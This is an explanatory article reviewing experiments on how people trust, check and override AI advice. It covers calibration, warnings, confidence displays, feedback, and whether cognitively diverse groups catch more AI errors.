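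People who know how reliable a system is do not always act on that knowledge. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored specialist knowledge. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the information helped users calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See's model would predict such gaps, because in it beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, someone who intends to check an output may not have time, or may doubt that they could do better.

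### From trust to scrutiny

The more people trust a system, the less reason they have to check it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of AI. Those with a higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. The study predates today's chatbots, but it is an early sign that better AI can lead to worse decisions if people stop contributing what they know.

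Later evidence from office work is consistent with this, though it is self-reported. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey could not show whether confidence in the AI caused the reduced thinking, or whether workers who thought less also made worse decisions. Some may have sensibly saved effort on tasks the AI does well.

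People who readily trust automation don't necessarily supervise it poorly. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that this may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what a system can do. Research on how people check AI needs to examine their trust in particular outputs, which is different from a general disposition to trust technology.

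### A chatbot that was wrong about half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all. Participants answered seven questions of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

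Some participants had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could consult it as much as they liked, or not at all, and typed their own final answer.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to the chatbot. In the other two, everyone had access except on one randomly placed question, which served as a comparison. The second tested a 30-second time limit on 485 people, and the third tested incentives combined with feedback on 450.

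| Experiment and group | Accuracy without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figures with AI for the second experiment cover only people who opened the chatbot at least twice, so they exaggerate its effect compared with the other rows. The pattern is clear from the first experiment alone, where access to a chatbot that was right raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and access to one that was wrong lowered it by about 14.

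People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence in each answer separately, confidence was practically the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. However, people who were 10 points more confident in an answer had 22% higher odds of being right.

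Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. Their theory adds AI as a "System 3" to psychologists' two systems of thinking, intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they think System 3 influences decisions today as much as the other two. Three experiments with puzzle questions cannot establish that broad a claim, but the effect on accuracy does not depend on the theory.

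### What the follow rates mean

In the first experiment, when participants opened the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions where its advice was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those questions.

People also chose whether to open the chatbot, and they probably did so more often when they trusted it or couldn't solve the question. Both make people more likely to follow its advice. A workplace system that shows its advice to everyone would reach a more sceptical group, so its follow rate could be lower even if it misled more people in total.

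Not everyone who followed wrong advice would otherwise have been right. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and those who worked alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong. The 14.3-point difference between working alone and having a wrong chatbot is a better measure of the harm, because Shaw and Nave assigned access at random. If the chatbot had no effect on questions where people didn't open it, all of that harm came from the 52.8% of questions where they did, and it amounts to about 27 points on those questions. On this estimate, people would otherwise have answered correctly in roughly a third of the cases where they followed wrong advice.

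The same problem affects how Shaw and Nave measure surrender. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, which counts as offloading, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%. But someone who thought hard, settled on the wrong answer of 10 cents and then asked the chatbot to confirm it would also count as having surrendered. Asking people for an answer before they could open the chatbot would have separated them from those who adopted its answer without working out their own.

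Participants in the first experiment also often under-relied on the chatbot. They left it closed on almost half of the questions, and when they opened it and it was right, they overrode it 7.3% of the time. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 67%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone and 90% for copying every answer. This isn't a forecast, because they would presumably have used a better chatbot more. It does show that the high follow rate and the neglect of good advice can occur together in the same people.

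### Time pressure, trust and the enjoyment of thinking

Time pressure hardly changed how people used the chatbot, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to make them rely on it more. People with 30 seconds per question opened the chatbot on 49.9% of the questions, and those without a limit on 53.9%. When the chatbot was wrong, people with the time limit followed it 72.3% of the time, and those without it 74.6%. The time limit did make people less accurate, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

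The time limit had a greater effect on people who resisted bad advice. When people consulted a wrong chatbot under time pressure, only 6.2% rejected its answer and found the right one, while 13.8% rejected it but still answered wrongly. Doubting the chatbot helped little without time to work out an alternative. A correct chatbot was especially valuable under time pressure, when its frequent users scored 71.3%, more than twice people's accuracy on the question without AI.

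In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more accurate than people who trusted it less when the chatbot was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people with more trust also opened the chatbot more often and followed its wrong answers more often. But participants reported their trust after answering the questions, so they may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

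Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and opened it less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting its wrong answers. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from opening the chatbot less often, which would also have made them miss some of its correct answers.

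### When a suggestion is surprising

People have little reason to question a wrong answer that looks natural, but a surprising one should give them more. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo examined how people respond to surprising answers. They distinguish engaged responses, where a person tries to understand a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it, from unengaged ones, where the person accepts or rejects it blindly.

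The participants solved four number puzzles. The first two taught them to expect sequences that always increase, and the third seemed to work the same way. After the third, the researchers told half of the participants that their answer was right and half that it was wrong, regardless of what they had written. On the fourth puzzle, some could view an AI suggestion that broke the expected pattern: 4, 12, 40, 28, 36. The researchers told them the tool had been 70% accurate in earlier tests.

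Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion in the first study, about 38% rejected it after trying to understand it and 33% rejected it blindly. Another 26% accepted it without being able to explain it, and only 3% accepted it with an explanation. Feedback on the previous puzzle strongly affected these choices. People who believed their method had worked had about 5.5 times the odds of blindly rejecting the suggestion. People who believed it had failed had about three times the odds of accepting the suggestion, and were also more likely to investigate it and then reject it.

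So an unexpected failure made people more open to the AI, with both good and bad effects. People who have just been right treat a strange suggestion as a malfunction, while those who have just been wrong look for a reason behind it and may assume there is one even if they can't find it.

The second study shows why looking for reasons doesn't always protect people from an AI's errors. Fifty master's students thought aloud while they solved the puzzles. Those who had received negative feedback spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Eleven students accepted the suggestion, and seven of them spent all their remaining time trying to justify it, without considering that there might be another solution. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". The student reframes the problem from finding the answer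 to explaining why the AI's answer is right, which makes the error harder to see.

It also makes engaged and unengaged acceptance harder to tell apart. Six students accepted the suggestion without finding an explanation, but five of them had searched for one. The first study had no recordings and counted everyone who accepted without an explanation as unengaged, so some of those people had probably tried and failed to find one. A manager who measured scrutiny by the time staff spent on each recommendation would rate such people highly, even though their search had failed.

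The suggestion in the first two studies was odd but had a valid explanation. In the third study, 163 people received negative feedback and then saw one of three suggestions or none. The suggestion either fitted the earlier puzzles, was the odd one, or was an absurd one with no valid pattern. People shown the absurd suggestion took longer than those shown none (118 seconds compared with 75), and fewer of them gave a valid answer (65% compared with 89.7%). Everyone shown the odd suggestion gave a valid answer. Number puzzles with false feedback are very different from medical decisions, but these results show that people can think harder about bad advice and do worse as a result.

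### Whether warnings improve discrimination

The simplest way to reduce excessive trust in an AI is to tell people that it can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease from tissue images by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong about the ten that had one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

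In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online and used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third also included a group that received no advice.

Testing whether a warning improved discrimination requires comparing the samples the AI got wrong with similar samples it got right. If the AI was wrong about samples with 40% dark cells, the best comparison is with samples that have 60% dark cells, which should be about equally hard.

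| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the mirror-image samples, where it was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1, told 80% correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1, told nothing | 29% | 5% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3, no AI | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, the warned groups made far fewer errors where the AI was wrong and only slightly more where it was right. In the first experiment, the warning that 20% of the recommendations were wrong prevented about 1.6 errors per person over the 60 samples and caused about 0.3 new ones.

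Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's risk of error than its accuracy, but the direct evidence for this is weak. People told that the AI was "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those told it was "80% correct", and differed significantly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

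The third experiment repeated the second with an extra control group, and the warning's benefit while participants had the AI's help nearly disappeared. Where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 32% for warned participants and 35% for unwarned ones, which is not a significant difference. The warning may have helped after the AI was switched off. On the kind of sample the AI had got wrong, the error rate was then 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned ones and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the people without AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning reduced errors.

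The good results also may not show that people became better at telling good advice from bad, because the task was easy. People without AI made about two errors in 60 samples, while the AI made ten. Someone who reacted to the warning by ignoring the AI completely would have got nearly everything right, including the samples on which its advice was good, so blanket distrust would look almost the same as careful discrimination. In the loan example, where the officers are usually worse than the system, the same reaction would lead to worse decisions. Vicente and Matute's results support warnings where people can easily check the advice themselves, but are much weaker evidence for warnings in work where people need the AI because they can't.

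In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3% on average, closer to the true figure of 16.7% than the groups told "20% wrong" (27.3%) or "80% correct" (35%). Yet the uninformed group followed the AI's bad advice most often. The errors always occurred on the same kind of sample, but many people in this group did not use what they knew about the AI to be more cautious with those samples.

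### Displayed confidence and self-confidence

A warning at the start applies equally to every output, whereas a confidence score beside each output could be more useful because it can vary. If the bank's system displayed 90% for regular salaries and 40% for irregular incomes, Ada could make the same decisions as Ben without having to discover the pattern. If it displayed 80% for everyone, the score would be correct on average but wouldn't help her decide which outputs to trust.

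Researchers often judge confidence by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group decisions by the confidence a person or system attached to them, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of decisions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number. A smaller value means better calibration. For the loan officers' trust, ECE is zero for both Ada and Ben, and 20 points for both Cleo and Dan. It does not reflect the five decisions that separate Ada from Ben or the 20 that separate Cleo from Dan, because it measures calibration, not resolution. A vendor who reports only that a system's confidence scores have a low ECE has not shown that the scores help users find the system's mistakes.

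The confidence an AI displays can also change people's confidence in their own decisions. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) used expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how closely people's self-confidence matched their accuracy when they worked with an AI. Their self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and this shift could persist after they stopped working with the AI. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the shift.

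This matters because people need an independent sense of their own accuracy to decide whose judgement to follow. Ben's trust in the scoring system is perfectly calibrated, but suppose he wrongly believes that he is right on only 35% of applicants with irregular incomes. Since the system is right on 40% of them, he will follow it and end up with 80 right decisions, the same as Ada. Correcting his view of the AI would not help, because his mistake is about his own accuracy. If his self-confidence also rises and falls with the number on the screen, comparing the two tells him little about whose judgement is better.

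*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) looked at whether people's confidence matches their correctness, as well as whether the AI's does. Its three user studies examined how the calibration of self-confidence relates to appropriate reliance, compared ways to improve that calibration, and tested the effects on people working with an AI that displayed its confidence. Calibrating self-confidence improved the joint performance of person and AI and made reliance more rational in some respects, but not all. In principle, this kind of training should make people who overrate themselves accept more advice and people who underrate themselves accept less, whereas a general warning pushes both groups in the same direction.

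### Feedback on errors

The clearest improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. In it, 238 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after every question whether they had been right. The other 212 received no such incentives or feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the incentives and feedback raised the rate of following right advice from 87.6% to 92.2% and cut the rate of following wrong advice from 80.0% to 57.7%. The gap between the two rates, which would be zero for someone who could not tell good advice from bad, grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35.

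A remedy that only lowered trust would have reduced both rates. But it is unclear how much, if anything, the participants learned about the chatbot. Its errors were random, so its past mistakes didn't help predict which answer would be wrong next. Participants had to work on a question themselves to catch an error, and the financial incentives and feedback evidently got them to do that, since accuracy without AI rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. The experiment always combined the incentives with the feedback, so it can't separate their effects.

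Wrong advice was still harmful. Without incentives and feedback, wrong chatbot advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 points compared with answering without AI. With them, it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, because participants would have done better on their own. The comparison is rough, since each participant answered only one question without AI. Still, it suggests that a higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI is doing less harm.

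The effect of feedback also depends on what it is about. Shaw and Nave's participants could learn that an answer they had copied was wrong, which gave them a reason to check the chatbot. Di Prisco and Dello Russo's participants were falsely told that their own method had failed on a puzzle without AI, and they became more willing to accept the AI's next suggestion. Accurate feedback could have a similar effect if it reports only a person's own mistakes. A nurse who hears about the sepsis case she missed, but never about the false alerts she acted on, has reason to trust the alerts more than their accuracy justifies.

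Few workplaces can tell people immediately whether each decision was right, but many could review a sample of past cases and report the AI's errors by type. Ada could use the separate figures of 90% and 40% to decide which applications to examine herself, while an overall accuracy of 80% would only confirm what she already believes about the scoring system.

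## Whether cognitively diverse groups catch more AI errors

If the loan officers Ada and Ben assessed applications together, Ben could tell Ada where the scoring system tends to fail, and she would make better decisions. Cognitive diversity, the second of the four proposed conditions, should help groups in this way, but only if the members know different things, share what they know and listen to one another.

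### How researchers measure diversity

Demographic diversity means differences in characteristics such as age, gender and nationality. Functional diversity means a mix of jobs, as in the cross-functional crisis teams of the Italian cases. Both often accompany differences in how people think, but don't guarantee them. For example, an engineer and a marketer who have worked together for ten years may make the same mistakes. People with the same job can also think differently, as when two engineers see a problem in opposite ways.

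Personnel records are enough to measure demographic and functional diversity. A common index is the chance that two members picked at random, with replacement, belong to different categories:

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the group in category $k$. Two engineers and two marketers score 0.5, and four engineers score zero.

Cognitive diversity is harder to measure. Some questionnaires ask people how they approach problems, while others ask how differently they think their colleagues approach them, which measures perceived diversity. Researchers can also observe how people judge the kind of case the group will face. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had participants predict, working alone, whether each of eight defendants would reoffend. To see how much race affected a participant's predictions, the researchers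 subtracted the share of White defendants the participant expected to reoffend from the share of Black defendants. Someone who expected three of four Black defendants and one of four White defendants to reoffend would score 0.5. The researchers calculated a similar score for the seriousness of the charge and used both scores to classify groups as more or less diverse.

This measure is closely tied to the task, which is a strength. But a group could count as cognitively diverse because one member was racially biased and the others weren't. Cognitive diversity is also different from having thoughtful members, since people who all enjoy effortful thinking may still share a blind spot.

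### Why it helps to make different mistakes

Suppose three managers estimate how many days a supplier will need for a delivery. They say 8, 12 and 16, and the true figure turns out to be 10. Their average is 12, so the group's squared error is 4. The managers' own squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, or 14.67 on average. Their diversity, the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average, is 10.67. These three numbers always fit together in the same way:

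$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's estimate, $\bar{x}$ is the group's average, $\theta$ is the true value and $n$ is the number of people. In words, group error equals average error minus diversity, which for the managers is 4 = 14.67 − 10.67. This holds because each person's error is the distance from their estimate to the group's average plus the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which adds up to zero over the whole group because the distances above and below the average cancel out.

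By this measure, a group's error can never be larger than the average of its members' errors. But the group doesn't always beat its best members, and here the managers who said 8 and 12 did just as well as the group. Averaging helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but a wild guess can add diversity and still make the group's estimate worse. If the third manager had said 22 instead of 16, diversity would have risen to 34.67, but the average error would have risen to 50.67 and the group's error to 16.

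Now suppose that all three managers read the same AI forecast first and move halfway towards it.

| | Estimates | Average error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8, 12, 16 | 14.67 | 10.67 | 4 |
| AI forecasts 14 days | 11, 13, 15 | 11.67 | 2.67 | 9 |
| AI forecasts 11 days | 9.5, 11.5, 13.5 | 4.92 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

With the forecast of 14 days, two of the three managers end up closer to the truth and the average error falls. If a study tested them one at a time, the AI would appear to have helped. But the group's error more than doubles. Everyone moves halfway towards the same number, which cuts the diversity of their estimates to a quarter, so averaging cancels out much less error.

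The forecast of 11 days reduces diversity by just as much, but the group still improves because the forecast is nearly right. So sharing an AI's advice isn't necessarily bad for a group, but it makes the group more dependent on the AI being right and less able to correct it. It can also hide the group's error. The managers' estimates ranged from 8 to 16 days before they read the forecast of 14, and from 11 to 15 afterwards. The narrower range looks more like agreement, but it no longer includes the true figure. The managers could avoid this by writing down their estimates before they see the forecast.

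### From noticing an error to overriding it

Many AI recommendations can't be averaged, because the group has to accept or reject them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, and 900 are right. Three reviewers each object to 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If they always objected to the same recommendations, three reviewers would be no better than one. The table shows what happens if their objections are independent.

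| Who can override the AI | Wrong recommendations rejected (out of 100) | Right recommendations rejected (out of 900) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| A single reviewer | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| Any one of three reviewers | 78 | 244 | 73% |
| Two of three reviewers together | 35 | 25 | 91% |

Three independent reviewers notice almost twice as many errors as one, but they also raise nearly three times as many false objections. If any objection leads to an override, the group does far worse than the AI alone. If two reviewers have to agree, the group catches slightly fewer errors than a single reviewer but is more accurate than the AI because it makes few harmful overrides.

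The group could also re-examine every recommendation that draws an objection. It would then review 322 recommendations to find 78 errors, which makes sense if a second look is reliable and reasonably quick. A diverse group raises more doubts, but whether they improve its decisions depends largely on how the group handles them.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the ablest individuals. They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12, tried them in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Group members took turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Ten solvers picked at random reached an average of about 94.5,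 compared with 92.6 for the ten that had done best on their own. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a big enough pool. Two of the conditions are that every solver sometimes gets stuck and that, for every solution short of the best, some solver can find a better one.

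In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Those assumptions guarantee that someone in a large random group can improve on any solution that isn't the best, while the group of "best" solvers ends up being copies of a single solver who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also found that the theorem was false without an extra assumption, and argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

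Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the diversity of the random groups does explain their success, and that choosing members at random is just one way to get diversity. That year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a ring of random values, how well a solver does on one problem predicts little about how it will do on the next. When they made the values less random, so that ability carried over better, groups of the best solvers could outperform random groups.

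Singer's reply seems right about the simulation, but Thompson's criticism of the theorem still matters for anyone who cites it as proof that companies should have diverse teams. The model is also hard to apply to AI advice, because Hong and Page's solvers can see at once whether a suggested point is higher than their current one, so they always accept a better one. When Ben says that a score is wrong, Ada can't look up the answer and has to decide whether to believe him.

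### Groups that received AI advice

In a 2023 experiment, Chiang and colleagues compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. Everyone predicted whether six defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to reach a consensus.

| | Individuals | Groups |
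|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 63% | 76% |
| Followed wrong advice | 53% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy was not significantly different. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice was 10 percentage points for individuals and 8 for groups, so discussion didn't make people noticeably better at telling the two apart.

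The chat logs suggest this was because many groups started from the AI's prediction, which opened every discussion, and some used it as a tiebreaker when they couldn't agree. One participant proposed to "just go with the machine". When the groups that used the AI as a tiebreaker disagreed, they relied on it more instead of looking more closely at the case. A rule requiring consensus makes this more likely, because it gives people a reason to look for a quick way to settle disagreements.

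The groups did have some advantages. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Their accuracy was almost equal for Black and White defendants, whereas individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants. Several other measures of fairness showed no significant difference.

In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues found that the more cognitively diverse groups relied on the AI significantly less than the others, but were no more accurate or fair. This is the most direct evidence on whether cognitive diversity leads groups to override AI, and it suggests that diversity produces more overrides but not better ones. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers sorted the groups by diversity afterwards, so the groups may have differed in other ways. COMPAS was also right about only 56.7% of the defendants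 in the pool of cases, little better than chance, so relying on it less could neither help nor hurt very much.

### Appointing a devil's advocate

A group that lacks disagreement can ask someone to play devil's advocate, arguing against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research showing that such role-playing lacks authenticity and can threaten the advocate's acceptance in the group. A chatbot in that role would not face this social risk.

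Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this idea with 120 groups and a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model. Participants first predicted on their own whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case. The chatbot argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority of the group. It either asked questions only at the start of the discussion or took part throughout.

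Only groups with a chatbot that challenged the AI throughout became significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), probably no more than seven percentage points. This result is fragile because the interval barely excludes zero and the study made several such comparisons. None of the four chatbots significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

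The researchers had also built a blind spot into the AI by leaving Black defendants with few prior offences out of its training data. In the main tasks, the AI was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Groups most needed help with these defendants, but their accuracy improved mainly on the others. The chatbot could disagree with the AI, but it lacked the knowledge that makes Ben's disagreement useful. It had the AI's predictions but no information about how the developers had trained the AI, so it had no particular basis for raising the right objection.

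Participants also didn't enjoy the experience much. Those in the most accurate groups wrote about 200 more words in their discussions, rated their own performance lowest, and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.8 versus 4.4 on a five-point scale). A manager who judged the method by team satisfaction would probably drop it.

Later work studies more realistic groups. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* examines a chatbot that plays devil's advocate in groups where some members have more power than others. It looks at whether people feel safe, voice their opinions and are satisfied with the process. These are preconditions for catching an error, but they don't show that a group caught one.

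*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which teams of child protection professionals were given an algorithm. It did not detect more efficient use of the algorithm in larger teams, but it did find greater gains in equity in them. Team size varied naturally from day to day, so other differences between those days may have contributed. The researchers also observed that team discussions helped keep the algorithm in use, though the same social support could also keep a bad algorithm in use.

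### When shared advice makes errors less alike

In the example of the three managers, sharing the same AI makes their errors more alike, but an experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital found the opposite. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 336 medical trainees to diagnose lung cancer and then had each one classify 30 CT scans as benign or malignant. Each trainee had AI help during a short training workshop, during the 30 cases, both or neither.

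The researchers combined the trainees' answers into committees of three that decided by majority vote. They also calculated how accurate the committees would have been if the members' errors had been independent.

| AI assistance | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
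| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, putting three trainees together added less than three points, because they tended to get the same scans wrong. With AI during diagnosis, it added about seven. Beginners who have just heard the same lecture share many misconceptions, and an AI that makes different mistakes can correct some of them. The narrowing effect appeared only slightly, when trainees had the AI in training but not afterwards. For them, the gap between the actual and independent committees was 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 for trainees who never had the AI.

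The committees that had the AI in both phases did better than the AI alone, which classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83.3%). They could do so because the trainees rejected the AI's classification about two thirds of the time on the five scans it got wrong, so a majority vote would usually have overruled it. The AI displayed a probability of cancer, which may have helped the trainees see when its classification was uncertain. The result might not carry over to a system that people usually follow even when it is wrong, like the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because a majority vote would then usually confirm the error.

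These committees were hypothetical and their members never met, so nobody could persuade the other two or give in to them. A real committee that discussed the scans might have done better or worse.

### Combining the answers of physicians and AI

If groups benefit from members who make different mistakes, an AI could be a useful member. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 responses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. A program then matched different names for the same disease and combined the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses nearer the top of a list and to lists from more accurate sources.

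Adding one physician's answer improved every model's result, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%.

For the best model, this means that the physician alone listed the right diagnosis in about 10% of all cases, and the model alone did in about 25%. A physician who always chose their own list over the model's would therefore lose more correct diagnoses than they gained. Combining the lists works better because nobody has to know in advance who is right. When several sources name the same disease, it rises to the top of the combined list, and they agree less often on a wrong one.

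The result depends on the physicians never having seen the models' answers. If they had read the AI's list first, some would probably have dropped the diagnosis that only they had thought of. So Zöller and colleagues show how much physicians can add to AI when they answer independently, not how often they catch an AI's errors in practice. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones miss fewer diagnoses, which leaves physicians less to correct. The editors who chose the cases may also have favoured interesting ones over routine ones.

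Using several AIs is another way to get independent opinions, but the AIs may be less independent than they look. The five models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. In two of the three tasks in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one, but five brought no further benefit, perhaps partly because models tend to agree with one another.

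### What AI did to specialists at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The employees spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

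Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. The second person therefore added very little to the average score once AI was available, but may have mattered more for exceptional ideas. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% of those from people who worked alone without it.

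When working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs without AI tended to produce either clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, probably because the more influential partner got their way. Pairs with AI produced more balanced ones.

This looks like a good outcome for product development, where a proposal has to both work and sell. It could make errors easier or harder to catch. A commercial employee who learns from the AI how a product works may be better able to question a colleague's technical claims. But if both partners learned from the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

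The experiment doesn't show whether cognitively diverse groups catch more AI errors, because it measured the quality of solutions, not error detection. Its most relevant result is about how people chose which of their five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI, and 20% expected by chance. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because all their ideas were better, but the difference suggests that people may judge ideas less well when an AI has helped to write them.

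If a company acted on these results by replacing pairs with single employees using AI, its average proposal would probably be about as good. But it would lose a second person who might have noticed a mistake, and nobody has measured the effect of that loss.

Garcia Quevedo, Glaser and Verzat (2025), in *Fast answers, shallow thinking*, worry about the same narrowing on a larger scale. They cite Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that heavy use of AI could create "monocultures" in science, in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI and see less need for people with different perspectives. Garcia Quevedo and colleagues recommend diverse teams as a safeguard, but present no data on whether such teams catch more errors. The Procter & Gamble results also suggest that a diverse team may lose some of its differences once everyone consults the same AI.

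### The missing experiment and the costs of disagreement

Hardly any studies have deliberately varied how differently group members think and then measured how they override AI. Chiang and colleagues measured cognitive diversity but didn't control it, and the Procter & Gamble experiment varied whether people had a partner from another function, not how differently the partners thought.

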